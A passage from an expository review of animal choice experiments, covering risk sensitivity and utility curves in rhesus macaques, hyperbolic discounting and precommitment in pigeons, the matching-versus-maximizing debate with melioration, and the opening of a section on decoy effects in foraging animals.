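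Bateson and Kacelnik (1995) report that theorists first rejected this idea because dividing total food by total time brings in more food, but that experiments increasingly supported something like it. They add that larger rewards often take longer to collect, so when amounts vary, times vary too. If every reward requires a 10-second wait and each pellet takes another second to eat, two pellets every time give a rate of 2/12, or 0.167 pellets per second. An equal chance of one or three pellets gives an average of 1/11 and 3/13, or 0.161. An animal that averages rates this way would slightly prefer the steady amount, so the same calculation can produce risk aversion for amounts and risk-seeking for delays.

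Neither explanation requires an animal to consider how much food it still needs, so neither predicts the reversal in the juncos. The best way to distinguish them from the energy-budget rule is to change the animal's reserves while keeping the options the same. If its taste for risk comes only from memory or timing, its choices should not change.

### Continuity and independence in macaques

In the continuity experiment, researchers at Cambridge came closer to telling animals the odds. Four rhesus macaques each completed more than 10,000 training trials with pictures of gambles for fruit juice. For two of them, the height of a bar showed the amount of juice and its width showed the probability. The other two saw the probability as a shaded part of a circle. Once a monkey had learned its code, the experimenters could show it new combinations of amount and probability. A monkey's choice and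 reward on one trial had little effect on its next choice.

The experimenters first checked transitivity with sets of three guaranteed amounts. In all 141 sets, the monkeys chose the larger amount of every pair more than half the time. In 125 of them, the preference for the largest amount over the smallest was also at least as strong as the preferences in the other two pairs, as one would expect if choices depend on how far apart the options are on a single scale.

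To test continuity, the experimenters offered a middle amount, such as 0.25 milliliters for certain, against a gamble between a larger amount and a smaller one. As the probability of the larger amount rose, all four monkeys went from mostly rejecting the gamble to mostly accepting it. Increasing the middle amount raised the probability at which they were indifferent. These results show that the monkeys traded amount against probability, because a monkey that always took the option with the largest possible reward, and considered probability only to break ties, would have had no such indifference point.

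However, the continuity axiom is easy to satisfy when the outcomes are small amounts of juice. It is more likely to fail when one outcome is so bad that an animal would not accept even a small chance of it, and no outcome in this experiment was that bad for the monkeys.

In a more demanding test, the switching points of two of the monkeys were each fitted with a single utility curve. The curves predicted the probabilities at which the monkeys were indifferent with typical errors of 0.028 and 0.052, compared with 0.108 and 0.274 for predictions based only on average juice. Both curves were S-shaped, which means that the monkeys sought risk when the amounts were small and avoided it when they were large.

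The monkeys' attitudes to risk were not completely stable. They drifted over weeks, and within a session all four monkeys became slightly more willing to gamble. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues suggest that the amount the monkeys had drunk contributed to the change within sessions. If so, the effect was the opposite of what the energy-budget rule would predict if applied to water, which is that monkeys should gamble less as they become less thirsty.

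The 2022 experiment tested independence in three macaques, using gambles over 0, 0.25 and 0.5 milliliters. Each monkey did 18 common-ratio tests and 18 common-consequence tests. In the common-consequence tests, the experimenters moved the same amount of probability from the middle reward to no reward in both options. Outright reversals, where a monkey significantly preferred one option before the change and the other afterward, occurred in 9 of the 108 tests. One monkey made eight of the nine reversals, all in the opposite direction from Allais's pattern.

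Smaller changes were much more common. The strength of preference changed significantly in 50 of the tests, but not all of these changes violate independence. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so a monkey that sometimes makes mistakes will split its choices more evenly between the two gambles. The common-consequence tests do not have this problem. In those tests, the monkeys' preferences changed significantly in 22 of 54 cases, and 17 of those changes were in the opposite direction from Allais's.

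The monkeys may still resemble people. Human studies have also found violations of the axiom in both directions, and many people comply with it. A statistical rule based on the monkeys' results correctly predicted the direction of the change in 32 of 39 human common-consequence studies. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues found that a model with distorted probabilities fitted the monkeys' choices better than expected utility did. They think the monkeys' long experience may explain why outright reversals were rare.

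### Whether risky and riskless choices reveal the same utility

A utility curve that fits one set of gambles may describe only how the animal handles that task. A curve that also predicted choices in a different task would be stronger evidence of a common value, since there is no reason to expect a rule of thumb that works for gambles to produce the same curve when the outcomes are certain.

Bujold, Seak and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing utility functions between risky and riskless choice in rhesus monkeys*, made this comparison in two macaques, testing one for 22 days and the other for 7. In the risky task, they found the certain amount of juice that a monkey treated as equal to an even gamble between 0.5 milliliters and nothing, and assigned that amount half the maximum utility. They then used an even gamble between that amount and nothing to find the amount with a quarter of the maximum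 utility, and continued this way until they could draw a curve.

In the riskless task, the monkey chose between two certain amounts that differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 milliliters, so it often picked the smaller one. The researchers assumed that utility rises more steeply where a monkey picks the larger amount more reliably, and they added up these increases to get a second utility curve.

The risky curves were strongly S-shaped, while the riskless curves were close to straight lines. Allowing for distorted probabilities brought them closer together, but they still differed significantly in both monkeys. The shape of a monkey's risky curve on a given day also did not predict the shape of its riskless curve. The riskless curves predicted how reliably the monkeys chose the larger of two certain amounts (correlations of 0.44 and 0.48), but the risky curves did not (correlations of about 0.1,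 not statistically significant).

These monkeys may have had no single utility for juice, or the riskless task may not have measured utility at all. Bujold and colleagues point out that choosing between two nearly equal certain amounts resembles a test of perception. A monkey that always wants more juice will make mistakes only when it cannot tell which bar is higher, so its mistakes depend more on its eyesight than on the value of the juice. The method also assumes that choices are equally noisy at all amounts. If they are not, the riskless curve will have the wrong shape.

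Studies of people have also given mixed results. Curves from risky choices have matched people's own judgments of value once researchers allowed for the way people distort probabilities, but they have usually not matched curves from choices between earlier and later rewards. For monkeys, Bujold and colleagues suggest comparing risky and riskless choices between bundles of rewards. The bundle experiments described earlier measured how much blackcurrant juice a monkey would give up for grape juice, which depends on the monkey's tastes as well as its ability to tell the bars apart. If the same exchange rate predicted its choices when both juices were uncertain, that would be better evidence that monkeys use one scale of value for both kinds of choice.

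## Delayed rewards and self-control in pigeons

In a delay experiment, unlike a gamble, the reward is certain, but the animal has to wait for it. Animals usually value a reward less the longer the wait, which psychologists call delay discounting. Discounting can be consistent, since a pigeon could always choose a little food now over more food later. But many pigeons choose the larger of two rewards when both are far off and the smaller, earlier one when it is close, even though the time between them is the same.

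### The hyperbolic formula

The usual formula for this behavior is

*V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*)

where *V* is the value of a reward, *A* its amount, *D* the delay and *k* the steepness of discounting. *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* traces the first formal treatment of discounting to the matching law, the theory of proportional choice mentioned earlier.

If *k* is 1 per second, a one-second delay halves the value of immediate food, but increasing a delay from ten seconds to eleven lowers the value by only 8 percent. Adding the same delay to two rewards can therefore reverse a choice between them. Suppose a pigeon can have 2 units of food after *t* seconds or 4 units after *t* + 4 seconds. When *t* is 0, the small reward is worth 2 and the large one 0.8. When *t* is 3, both are worth 0.5. When *t* is 10, the small reward is worth 0.18 and the large one 0.27, so the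 pigeon prefers the large one.

Exponential discounting at one fixed rate cannot produce a reversal. If a reward keeps a fraction *δ* of its value for every second of delay, the large reward is worth 4*δ*^(*t*+4) and the small one 2*δ*^*t*. The ratio of large to small is 2*δ*^4, which does not depend on *t*. If *δ* is 0.8, the ratio is 0.82 and the small reward is always worth more. If *δ* is 0.9, the ratio is 1.31 and the large one is. An exponential discounter can reverse only if its rate varies, for example if it discounts large rewards more slowly than small ones.

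The psychologist James Mazur devised the adjusting-delay procedure to measure how a reward's value falls as its delay grows. A pigeon chooses between a small reward after a fixed delay and a larger one after an adjustable delay. The experimenter lengthens the adjustable delay when the bird favors the larger reward and shortens it when the bird favors the smaller one, until the bird chooses the two about equally often. The experimenter then repeats this with other fixed delays and plots the adjusted delay against the fixed one.

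*Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* gives the formulas' predictions for this plot. Under exponential discounting, the adjusted delay exceeds the fixed delay by a constant number of seconds, so the line has a slope of 1. Under hyperbolic discounting, the slope equals the ratio of the larger amount to the smaller. With amounts of 2 and 4 units and a *k* of 1, the adjusted delay is one second more than twice the fixed delay, so a fixed delay of three seconds gives an adjusted delay of seven, which is the tie in the example above. Mazur reported in 1987 that pigeons' lines had slopes greater than 1. This result rules out exponential discounting at a single rate, but not exponential discounting at different rates for different amounts.

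Mazur and Biondi, in *Delay-amount tradeoffs in choices by pigeons and rats*, used the procedure with three pairs of amounts and concluded that rats may discount four or five times more slowly than pigeons. An animal that discounts slowly may not reverse its preference. With a *k* of 0.2, the large reward in the example is worth 2.2 even when the small one is immediate, so the animal chooses the large one at every delay.

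An exponential curve describes some animals' choices slightly better than a hyperbolic one. In *Ventral striatum supports Methylphenidate therapeutic effects on impulsive choices*, three monkeys chose between a small immediate reward and larger delayed ones. Both curves came close to their choices, but the exponential one fitted better in 85 percent of cases. Because the small reward was always immediate, the experiment couldn't test whether the monkeys would reverse their preference when both rewards were delayed.

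The exponential and hyperbolic curves may also be related. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, describe a model in which many exponential discounters, each with its own rate, work in parallel and the animal acts on the average of their valuations. If their values of *δ* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 1/(1 + *D*), a hyperbola with a *k* of 1. The animal's ranking of the two rewards could then change as they drew nearer, even though each discounter's ranking would stay the same.

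### Reversals as both rewards recede

Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, tested six pigeons with nearly the same rewards as in the example. A peck on a green key gave two seconds of food after a delay *D*, and a peck on a white key gave four seconds of food after *D* + 4 seconds. Every trial lasted 60 seconds whatever the bird did, so taking the small reward did not bring the next trial sooner. *D* started at 0.01 seconds. For three birds, it then rose in steps to 12 seconds and dropped back. For the other three, it jumped to 12 seconds and came down in steps. The experiment took 320 sessions over 11 months.

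All six birds at first preferred the small reward, and all six switched to the large one at some delay below 8 seconds. When *D* returned to a hundredth of a second, four birds went back to the small reward on nearly every trial, but the other two kept taking the large one on every trial. The delays alone therefore do not determine what a pigeon chooses. Nor does the order of the delays explain the two birds' choices, since one came from each group. They may have formed a habit, like the rat whose root beer consumption did not go back to its old level when the old prices returned.

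In another experiment from 1981, described in Mazur's textbook chapter *Choice*, Green, Fischer, Perlow and Sherman let pigeons choose between two seconds of grain after a two-second delay and six seconds of grain after a six-second delay. The birds chose the small reward on nearly every trial and so lost about two thirds of the grain they could have had. When the experimenters added 18 seconds to both delays, the birds chose the large reward on more than 80 percent of trials.

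The theory predicts the reversal, but the first half of the result does not fit the formula if six seconds of grain is worth three times as much as two. With a *k* of 1, the small reward would be worth 2/3 and the large one 6/7, and the large one is worth more for any other *k* too. The formula does fit if six seconds of grain is worth only twice as much as two, which is plausible for a bird that fills up as it eats, but a formula is easier to fit when the researcher can adjust the value of the food as well as the rate of discounting.

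Pigeons are also less likely to wait when they can see the food. Mazur's chapter reports that Grosch and Neuringer's pigeons waited 15 seconds for a preferred grain on about 80 percent of trials, when they could have pecked a key to get a less preferred grain at once. When both grains were visible behind a transparent barrier, the birds waited on only about 15 percent of trials. The delay was the same in both cases, so a single value of *k* cannot describe the birds' choices in both.

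### Pigeons that close off a later choice

In these experiments, a bird chose only once per trial, either shortly before the rewards or long before them, so it could not change its mind about the same meal. A bird that prefers the large reward well in advance, but would take the small one when it is close, has a reason to remove the later choice. Researchers call removing that choice precommitment.

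In an experiment Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green published in 1972, pigeons always chose two seconds of immediate access to grain over four seconds of access after a four-second delay. Rachlin and Green then added a choice between two keys before this one. After a wait of *T* seconds, one key led to the original choice and the other led only to the larger, delayed reward. When *T* was short, the birds picked the key that led to both options and then took the smaller reward, but when *T* was long, they picked the key that led only to the larger one.

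The wait was the same for both keys, so saving time does not explain why the birds committed themselves. A general dislike of choosing does not explain it either, because pigeons in other experiments preferred having two usable keys to one, even when they rarely or never used the second.

In George Ainslie's experiment, which Rachlin first described in a 1970 book and Ainslie reported in detail in 1974, a pigeon that pecked a lit key got a small amount of food immediately, and one that held off got more food after a delay. Most of the birds pecked on more than 95 percent of trials. Earlier in the trial, Ainslie lit the key in a different color, and a peck then prevented the small, immediate reward from being offered. Three of the ten birds consistently made this early peck, which forced them to wait for the larger reward. In control trials, the early peck did not remove the immediate reward,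 and the birds did not make it, so they were not simply attracted to the color or pecking at anything that lit up.

Ainslie, in *Annotated Bibliography*, acknowledges that only a minority of birds learned this, but argues that the learning was robust and shows that these birds "were motivated to forestall their own future behavior". On this reading, a pigeon can have a preference about its own later choices, which is a much stronger claim than that it prefers one reward to another.

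The learned value of the key is a simpler explanation. In the earlier example, a peck ten seconds ahead leads to 4 units of food after 14 seconds, with a value of 0.27. Not pecking leads to the small reward after ten seconds, which the bird ends up taking, with a value of 0.18. A bird that has been through both sequences many times can learn that the early key is worth more without anticipating any temptation. The control doesn't rule this out, because when the early peck changes nothing, both sequences end the same way and the key has no extra value to learn.

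Kurth-Nelson and Redish describe two ways precommitment could arise. A single habit-learning system could produce it purely from the rewards that follow each action, or a deliberating system could foresee what a more impulsive system will do and act to prevent it. They say nobody yet knows how far precommitment depends on such foresight. It would be evidence of foresight if a bird that had learned what each key does, but had never gone through the whole sequence, committed itself at the first opportunity. Ainslie's birds don't provide this evidence, because they learned by repetition.

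Pigeons also make commitments that are not binding. In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), pigeons could choose a situation in which taking the small early reward brought a punishment. They sometimes chose this situation and then took the small reward anyway, so they were punished and missed the larger reward. This behavior fits better with the idea that each choice reflected what the options were worth to the bird at the time than with the idea that the birds were planning around their own weakness.

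The pattern also appears in rats choosing between shocks. According to Mazur's chapter, the rats tended to choose a large delayed shock over a smaller one that came sooner, but they frequently chose the smaller, earlier shock if they could commit themselves a few seconds beforehand.

### The pause after a reward

All these interpretations assume that the animals discount delayed rewards. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, note that experiments on animals often find that a delay of a few seconds halves a reward's value, a rate that is very unlikely under evolutionary models. An animal that discounted so steeply in the wild would rarely travel to a better feeding place.

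Pigeons may choose the small, early reward because they ignore the pause between a reward and the next choice. Experimenters usually make this pause longer after the early reward so that all trials take the same time. In Ainslie and Herrnstein's first condition, a bird waited about 58 seconds for its next choice after taking the small reward and about 52 seconds after taking the large one. Choosing the large reward therefore gave it more food over a whole session. But an animal that ignores the pause will judge the small reward to be the faster way to get food.

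David Stephens and Dick Anderson tested this idea on blue jays in 2001. They compared the standard task with one that resembled foraging, where a jay at a food patch either stayed for more food or left for a new patch. *Optimal Short-Sighted Rules* reports that immediate consequences strongly influenced the jays' choices in the standard task, while their choices in the patch task seemed to serve their long-term food intake.

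A single short-sighted rule, to maximize food per second until the next reward, can account for both results. In the standard task, a jay might choose between two pellets after 5 seconds and four after 15, with a pause of 30 seconds after either. The rule ignores this pause and so favors the small reward (0.4 pellets per second against 0.27), although the large one brings more food per second when the pause is counted (4/45, or 0.089, against 2/35, or 0.057). In a patch, a jay that has found two pellets after 5 seconds can stay 10 seconds for two more, or leave, travel for 30 seconds and find two pellets after another 5. Staying yields 0.2 pellets per second and leaving 0.057, so the rule favors staying, which is also best in the long run. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* explains that the pause follows the reward in the standard task but comes before the next reward in a patch, where the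 animal cannot overlook it.

This account and hyperbolic discounting are hard to distinguish. An animal that maximizes its rate of food intake but treats every pause as lasting *w* seconds values a reward at *A*/(*D* + *w*). Multiplying by *w* gives *A*/(1 + *D*/*w*), which is the hyperbolic formula with *k* equal to 1/*w*. A pigeon with a *k* of 1 per second will therefore make the same choices as one that doesn't discount but treats every pause as lasting one second. Reversals and precommitment follow from both accounts.

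The accounts differ in what should happen when the pause becomes easier to notice. A pure discounter cares only about the delay before the reward, so its choices should not change. Tommy Blanchard, John Pearson and Benjamin Hayden reported in 2013 that monkeys responded to the length of the pause but greatly underestimated it. Kane and colleagues (2019), in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, say that two ways of drawing attention to the pause, an explicit cue to its length and a small reward at its end, both reduce measured discounting. In his review *Time discounting and time preference in animals*, Hayden argues from such findings that the standard tasks may greatly overestimate how much animals discount.

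Blanchard and Hayden then had four monkeys alternate between the standard task and a patch task, and the monkeys were significantly more patient in the patch task. Optimal foraging equations with no adjustable parameters fitted their behavior in the patch task well, but the *k* from the standard task fitted it poorly. A monkey that was unusually patient in one task on a given day was no more likely to be patient in the other. This suggests that *k* does not measure a general attitude to waiting.

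Rats are a counterexample, because Kane and colleagues found similar biases in both tasks. The rats favored immediate rewards in the standard task and stayed too long at a patch that was running out in the foraging task. Overlooking the pause does not explain why they stayed too long, because the travel time comes before the next reward, where the rat should notice it. Some animals may therefore really discount delayed rewards, though probably less steeply than the standard task suggests.

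### Which choice reveals the preference

Economists who use revealed preference infer a ranking from a choice. If a pigeon chooses a large reward over a small one ten seconds in advance, but chooses the small one when it is available immediately, an observer infers two opposite rankings. The options are the same both times, so the difference comes from the timing.

In Rachlin and Green's experiment, the early and late choices concerned the same delivery of grain, and the pigeons' ranking of that delivery changed as it came closer. An economist could avoid the contradiction by treating food now and food in ten seconds as different goods. The hyperbolic formula then gives the pigeon one consistent ranking at each moment, but the ranking of the same delivery still changes over time. In *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing*, Ainslie points out that a trader could exploit such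 a chooser by buying from it when its valuation is low and selling back when the valuation is high.

Another answer is that the late choice is a lapse, but this is hard to apply to pigeons. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Ainslie describes impulsiveness as a temporary preference for something poorer by the person's usual standards, and in a pigeon experiment the experimenter determines what is usual. A bird that makes 40 choices a day will usually be impulsive if the small reward is immediately available, and usually patient if 12 seconds of delay are added. Precommitment doesn't show that the early preference is the real one either. Only the earlier choice can block the other, so the early preference would prevail even if it were no more genuine.

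One could instead favor whichever choice brings the pigeon more food, but that standard comes from the observer. If the pigeon has always been trying to eat as fast as possible but misjudges the pause, its choices when the pause is clearly marked are the best guide to that aim. An observer who concludes this is using a theory of what the pigeon perceives to correct its choices, and is no longer reading its preference directly from them.

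## Matching and maximizing when rewards come at two rates

In most delay experiments, a pigeon makes one choice per trial. When two keys stay available for a whole session, it divides thousands of pecks between them. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether the pigeon does this by ranking overall results, such as total food, or only by shifting toward whichever key is currently the better source of food.

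Many of these experiments use variable-interval schedules, in which a timer runs for an unpredictable period, averaging perhaps three minutes, and then makes a reward available. The next peck collects the reward, and earlier pecks earn nothing. A pigeon that already pecks often therefore gains very little by pecking faster, whereas on a ratio schedule twice as many pecks earn about twice as many rewards.

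### The matching law

Herrnstein (1961), in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response as a Function of Frequency*, gave three hungry pigeons two keys, each with its own variable-interval schedule. The two schedules together always offered 40 rewards an hour, each consisting of four seconds of access to grain, but the split between the keys varied. After weeks on the same pair of schedules, a bird's share of pecks on a key came within about 8 percentage points of the share of rewards it got there. This is the matching law:

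*B*₁/(*B*₁ + *B*₂) = *R*₁/(*R*₁ + *R*₂)

where *B* is the number of pecks on a key and *R* the number of rewards from it.

In one condition, one key offered a reward every 9 minutes on average and the other every 1.8 minutes, or about 6.7 and 33.3 an hour. The poorer key supplies a sixth of the rewards, so a bird that follows matching and pecks 3,000 times an hour should peck that key 500 times and the richer key 2,500 times. Matching therefore gives the bird the same number of rewards per peck on both keys, one for every 75 pecks, even though the richer key offers five times as many rewards.

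The close match depended on a rule that no peck could earn food for 1.5 seconds after a bird switched keys. Without this rule, two birds that got about 66 percent of their rewards from one key gave it only 50 and 56 percent of their pecks. Herrnstein suggests that food sometimes arrived on the first peck after a switch and so rewarded switching itself. Researchers call such overly even divisions undermatching. William Baum's generalized matching law of 1974 allows for it:

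*B*₁/*B*₂ = *c*(*R*₁/*R*₂)^*s*

An *s* below 1 produces undermatching, and *c* measures a constant bias toward one key. If *s* is 0.8 and there is no bias, a key that gives five times as many rewards as the other gets only 3.6 times as many pecks. Katzen and colleagues fitted a curve of the same form to their worm data, with food densities in place of rewards.

Herrnstein proposed that a pigeon pecks each key in proportion to the rewards from that key alone, without comparing the two keys. This would produce matching even if the bird had no preference between them. But he also noted that animals with only one key or lever do not respond in strict proportion to their rewards.

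### Why two interval schedules cannot separate the theories

In 1976 Howard Rachlin, Leonard Green, Kagel and Battalio proposed instead that animals maximize their total rate of reward, and that matching is a by-product. On two interval schedules, the two theories predict almost the same behavior. Prelec (1982), in *Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function*, approximates the reward rate on an interval key as

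*r* = *b*/(*Vb* + *a*)

where *b* is the number of pecks per minute, *V* is the average interval in minutes, and *a* is the number of pecks the bird in effect loses by being slow to switch keys.

With this formula, one extra peck per minute adds about *a*(*r*/*b*)² rewards per minute. A bird that maximizes food has to make this gain equal on both keys, because otherwise it could get more by moving pecks from one to the other. If *a* is the same for both keys, then *r*/*b*, the average reward per peck, must also be equal on both, as matching requires.

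The total number of rewards also changes very little near the maximum. Suppose a bird makes 100 pecks a minute on keys that average three and six minutes per reward, and *a* is 3. It earns the most, 29.56 rewards an hour, by pecking the richer key twice as often as the poorer one. Pecking both equally earns 29.51, and pecking the poorer key twice as often still earns 99.3 percent of the maximum. Prelec calculates that a bird would need hundreds of hours to learn which division earns the most, because the number of rewards in an hour varies by about five by chance. Many animals match within a session or two, which suggests that they do not find the maximum by comparing totals, although they end up close to it.

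### One interval key and one ratio key

An experimenter can separate the theories by replacing one interval schedule with a ratio schedule. Prelec illustrates the conflict with a game. Choosing A wins a prize 3 percent of the time. On every trial, if there is no prize behind B, one appears with a probability of 2 percent and stays until the player chooses B. The best strategy is to keep repeating twelve choices of A followed by one of B, which wins 4.55 prizes per 100 trials. With this strategy, a choice of B wins 23 percent of the time, almost eight times as often as a choice of A.

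A player who matches chooses B so often that B gives a prize only 3 percent of the time, the same as A. If the player mixes the two at random, this means choosing B on about two thirds of trials. The player wins 3 prizes per 100 trials and would win just as many by never choosing B.

The same formula shows how much the two predictions differ for pigeons. If a ratio key delivers a reward once every *N* pecks on average, an extra peck always adds 1/*N*. A maximizer should peck the interval key only until *a*(*r*/*b*)² falls to 1/*N*. If *a* is 1 and *N* is 100, the interval key still yields one reward per 10 pecks at that point, ten times as much per peck as the ratio key. The bird should therefore favor the ratio key ten times as strongly as matching predicts. *The Empirical Claims of Maximization Theory* (Prelec, 1983) reports an observed bias of only about 2. When researchers measure time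 instead of pecks, there is a slight bias toward the interval key.

These figures come from an experiment that Herrnstein and Gene Heyman published in 1979. According to Prelec, the four pigeons missed an average of 60 rewards an hour, or 30 percent of their total rate, by not dividing their pecks in the best way. In three conditions, the ratio key gave a reward every 30 pecks on average, while the interval key made one available every 40, 30 or 15 seconds on average. Two birds hardly used the ratio key. The other two earned averages of 269, 249 and 271 rewards an hour, although the number available on the interval key rose from 90 to 120 and then 240 an hour.

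Matching predicts this odd result. If both keys yield one reward per 30 pecks, a bird that pecks 8,000 times an hour gets about 267 rewards, no matter how often the interval key makes rewards available. As the interval key improved, the birds shifted enough pecks to it from the ratio key to cancel the gain. They could have collected many of the extra rewards by pecking as they had before.

To test whether the birds might have avoided the ratio key because it took more effort, Heyman and Herrnstein (1986), in *More on concurrent interval-ratio schedules*, made both options require the same effort. As Herrnstein (1990) explains in *Rational Choice Theory*, the pigeons switched between the options with a single peck. One option's timer ran only while the pigeon was choosing it, and the other's ran all the time. In one condition, two birds began by spending a quarter or less of their time on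 the option whose timer always ran, which was close to the best strategy. Over several weeks they spent steadily more time on it, and their food rate fell by more than a third. Across the whole experiment, the pigeons earned less than they would have by dividing their time at random.

James Mazur also reported in 1981 that maximization failed to predict what pigeons did in a different two-key experiment. Outside the laboratory, Alasdair Houston found in 1986 that pied wagtails near Oxford spent too much time at a food source they needed to visit only occasionally.

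Matching itself may be weaker evidence than it seems. *Matching and Maximizing on Concurrent Variable-Interval, Variable-Ratio Schedules* reports computer simulations in which the share of responses matched the share of rewards regardless of the simulated chooser's preference. A bird's choices affect how many rewards it gets from each key, so its pecks may be determining the split of rewards. Matching cannot be automatic on every such schedule, since the best strategy in Prelec's game is far from matching. The simulations also don't explain why the pigeons settled on divisions that lost them so much food.

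### Melioration

In *Melioration and behavioral allocation*, Herrnstein and Vaughan (1980) explained matching by melioration, the process of shifting toward whichever option currently yields more reward per response or per unit of time. The animal stops shifting when all the options it still uses yield reward at the same rate.

Suppose a player starts Prelec's game with the best strategy. B yields a prize 23 percent of the time and A only 3 percent, so the player begins to choose B more often. Prizes then have less time to appear, and B yields them less often. B is still better than A, so the player keeps shifting until B also yields a prize only 3 percent of the time. The total has fallen from 4.55 prizes to 3, but the player never compared the two totals, so melioration does not require ranking overall outcomes.

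In *Melioration, Matching, and Maximization*, Vaughan (1981) made the reward rate on each of two keys depend on how a pigeon had recently divided its time between them. The birds shifted toward the key with the higher current rate, even when this lowered their total reward. In a 2018 replication by Bland and colleagues, most pigeons also followed changes in the current reward rates.

People can make the same mistake. Herrnstein describes an experiment in which volunteers earned a few cents for every press of either of two keys. After a press on key 1, the wait for the next trial was two seconds shorter than after a press on key 2. But the more often a person had chosen key 1 in the last ten trials, the longer both waits became. The wait was six seconds for someone who always chose key 1 and four seconds for someone who always chose key 2. The volunteers knew that they should complete as many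 trials as possible in ten minutes, yet 16 of the 17 chose key 1 most of the time.

### The dispute over leisure

In 1981 Rachlin, Battalio, Kagel and Green defended maximization by arguing that animals maximize a utility that includes leisure as well as food, as in the income-leisure model, and that allows goods to be imperfect substitutes. The rats that shifted presses toward food when each press earned less of it support the claim about substitutes, since a rat that simply followed the lever with the higher return would have shifted presses away from food. Prelec concedes that simple matching theory does not cover rewards of different kinds.

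Leisure could explain the ratio-interval results because a bird on an interval schedule can rest while the timer runs, whereas resting on a ratio schedule delays food. A bird that values rest might therefore accept less food in exchange for more time on the interval key.

Prelec objects that the value of leisure can affect how many times a bird pecks in an hour, but not how it should divide those pecks between the keys. For any given number of pecks, the bird has the same time left to rest however it divides them, so it should choose the division that brings the most food.

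Kagel, Battalio and Green (1983), in *Matching versus maximizing*, disputed this reasoning and presented data that they believed favored maximization. They argued that each additional peck takes a bird more effort than the last. According to Prelec, this helps the theory only if effort rises separately for each key. Suppose the effort on a key is the square of the number of pecks there. Then 50 pecks on each key take 5,000 units of effort, while 90 on one and 10 on the other take 8,200, although both total 100 pecks. With this assumption, the theory fits the birds' choices, but only if the birds have an unexplained taste for dividing their pecks evenly.

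An experiment designed to remove most of the benefit of leisure supported maximization better. *Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio-Interval Schedules* (Green, Rachlin and Hanson, 1983) reports the bias toward the ratio key that maximization predicts. Prelec, discussing Green's data from a similar design, accepts that they contradict matching but says they also contradict maximization. In that design, pecks on either key, rather than time, brought the next interval reward closer, so the bird gained nothing by resting. With ratios of 15, 30, 60 and 90 pecks per reward, maximization predicts biases from about 4 to 9.5, but the birds' biases did not follow this pattern.

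### Predicting choices on a new schedule

A utility function that includes leisure, effort and tastes for particular divisions can fit almost any choice after the fact. Herrnstein complains that only the behavior from which researchers infer such a function limits it. Like any utility function, the one in Kagel's *Maximization theory vindicated* (1981) gives the chosen option the highest value. This would explain nothing if researchers could assign new values for each experiment, but the article requires the values to stay the same when the schedule changes. Researchers can therefore estimate them on one schedule and use them to predict choices on another.

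Prelec applies this test to a pigeon that pecked 72 times a minute on a single key, which offered a reward every 5.4 minutes on average. At that rate, an extra peck added about 1/150,000 of a reward. If the bird was maximizing, it should also peck at least as fast on a ratio schedule that gives one reward per 150,000 pecks, which would bring it food about every 35 hours. Matching predicts the same rate on a schedule that requires about 400 pecks per reward, which is much more realistic.

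Kagel and colleagues objected that so little food could not make up for the effort of pecking. Prelec agreed that no pigeon would work for so little, and asked why the bird accepted the same return for its last pecks on the interval schedule. He also cited a schedule of Vaughan's that stores up rewards at a constant rate whether or not the bird pecks. A bird that pecks just fast enough to collect the rewards gets all of them, and further pecks earn nothing, yet pigeons peck about as much as on an ordinary interval schedule.

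Adjustable terms can also make matching theory more flexible. Prelec explains the bias of about 2 by supposing that pigeons peck faster on ratio keys, and he allows the value of food to fall as a bird eats more. *Is There a Decisive Test Between Matching and Maximizing?* (1988) treats the two theories as compatible descriptions and allows that a maximizer may be discounting delayed rewards. In Prelec's game, for example, choosing B now reduces the chance that B will be rewarded later, but a player who cares mostly about the next few trials will give little weight to this.

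In these experiments, a local rule usually predicts pigeons' choices on new schedules better than a ranking by total food. On two interval schedules, a pigeon that meliorates collects nearly all the available food, so it appears to rank divisions of its choices by total food. The two birds whose food rate fell by more than a third had experienced the better division and left it. Revealed preference would imply that they ranked less food above more, but melioration explains the change without assuming that they ranked the totals.

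## Cycles and decoys in birds, bees, slime molds and ant colonies

The pigeons in the matching experiments faced the same two keys for weeks at a time. If an animal ranks its options, the ranking should hold when the available options change. Since the 1990s, biologists have tested this by offering three or more options in pairs to look for cycles, and by adding a poor option to see whether it changes how animals choose between the others.

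### Regularity, independence and cycles

Suppose a bee makes 60 of 100 visits to flower A and 40 to flower B. An experimenter then adds a poorer flower, C, which gets 10 of the bee's next 100 visits. Regularity requires that adding an option never makes an animal more likely to choose an existing one, so A should get at most 60 visits and B at most 40. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that C not affect the bee's preference between A and B. Researchers usually take this to mean that the ratio of A to B stays at 3 to 2, which gives A 54 visits and B 36. If the bee makes 58 visits to A and 32 to B, it violates independence but not regularity. If it makes 65 to A and 25 to B, it violates both. In both cases C is a decoy, an option the bee rarely chooses but that shifts its choice between the others.

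Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002), in *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, connect these requirements to two ways of valuing an option. In absolute evaluation, an animal judges each option alone, so an option's value does not depend on what else is available. In comparative evaluation, it judges the options against each other, for example by checking which flower holds more nectar and which is easier to reach. If the values are fixed and the animal chooses each option in proportion to its value, the three flowers get these shares:

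*V*ᴀ/(*V*ᴀ + *V*ʙ + *V*ᴄ), *V*ʙ/(*V*ᴀ + *V*ʙ + *V*ᴄ) and *V*ᴄ/(*V*ᴀ + *V*ʙ + *V*ᴄ)

Dividing A's share by B's leaves *V*ᴀ/*V*ʙ, which is the same with or without C.

However, absolute evaluation does not always preserve this ratio. The value a bee assigns to each flower might vary from visit to visit, with the bee always choosing the flower it values most at that moment. If C resembles B and tends to seem good when B does, it will take more visits from B than from A. But adding C cannot increase visits to A or B, so a violation of regularity is stronger evidence of comparative evaluation than a change in the ratio. A decoy that helps the option it resembles is also good evidence, because under absolute evaluation the decoy should compete mainly with that option.

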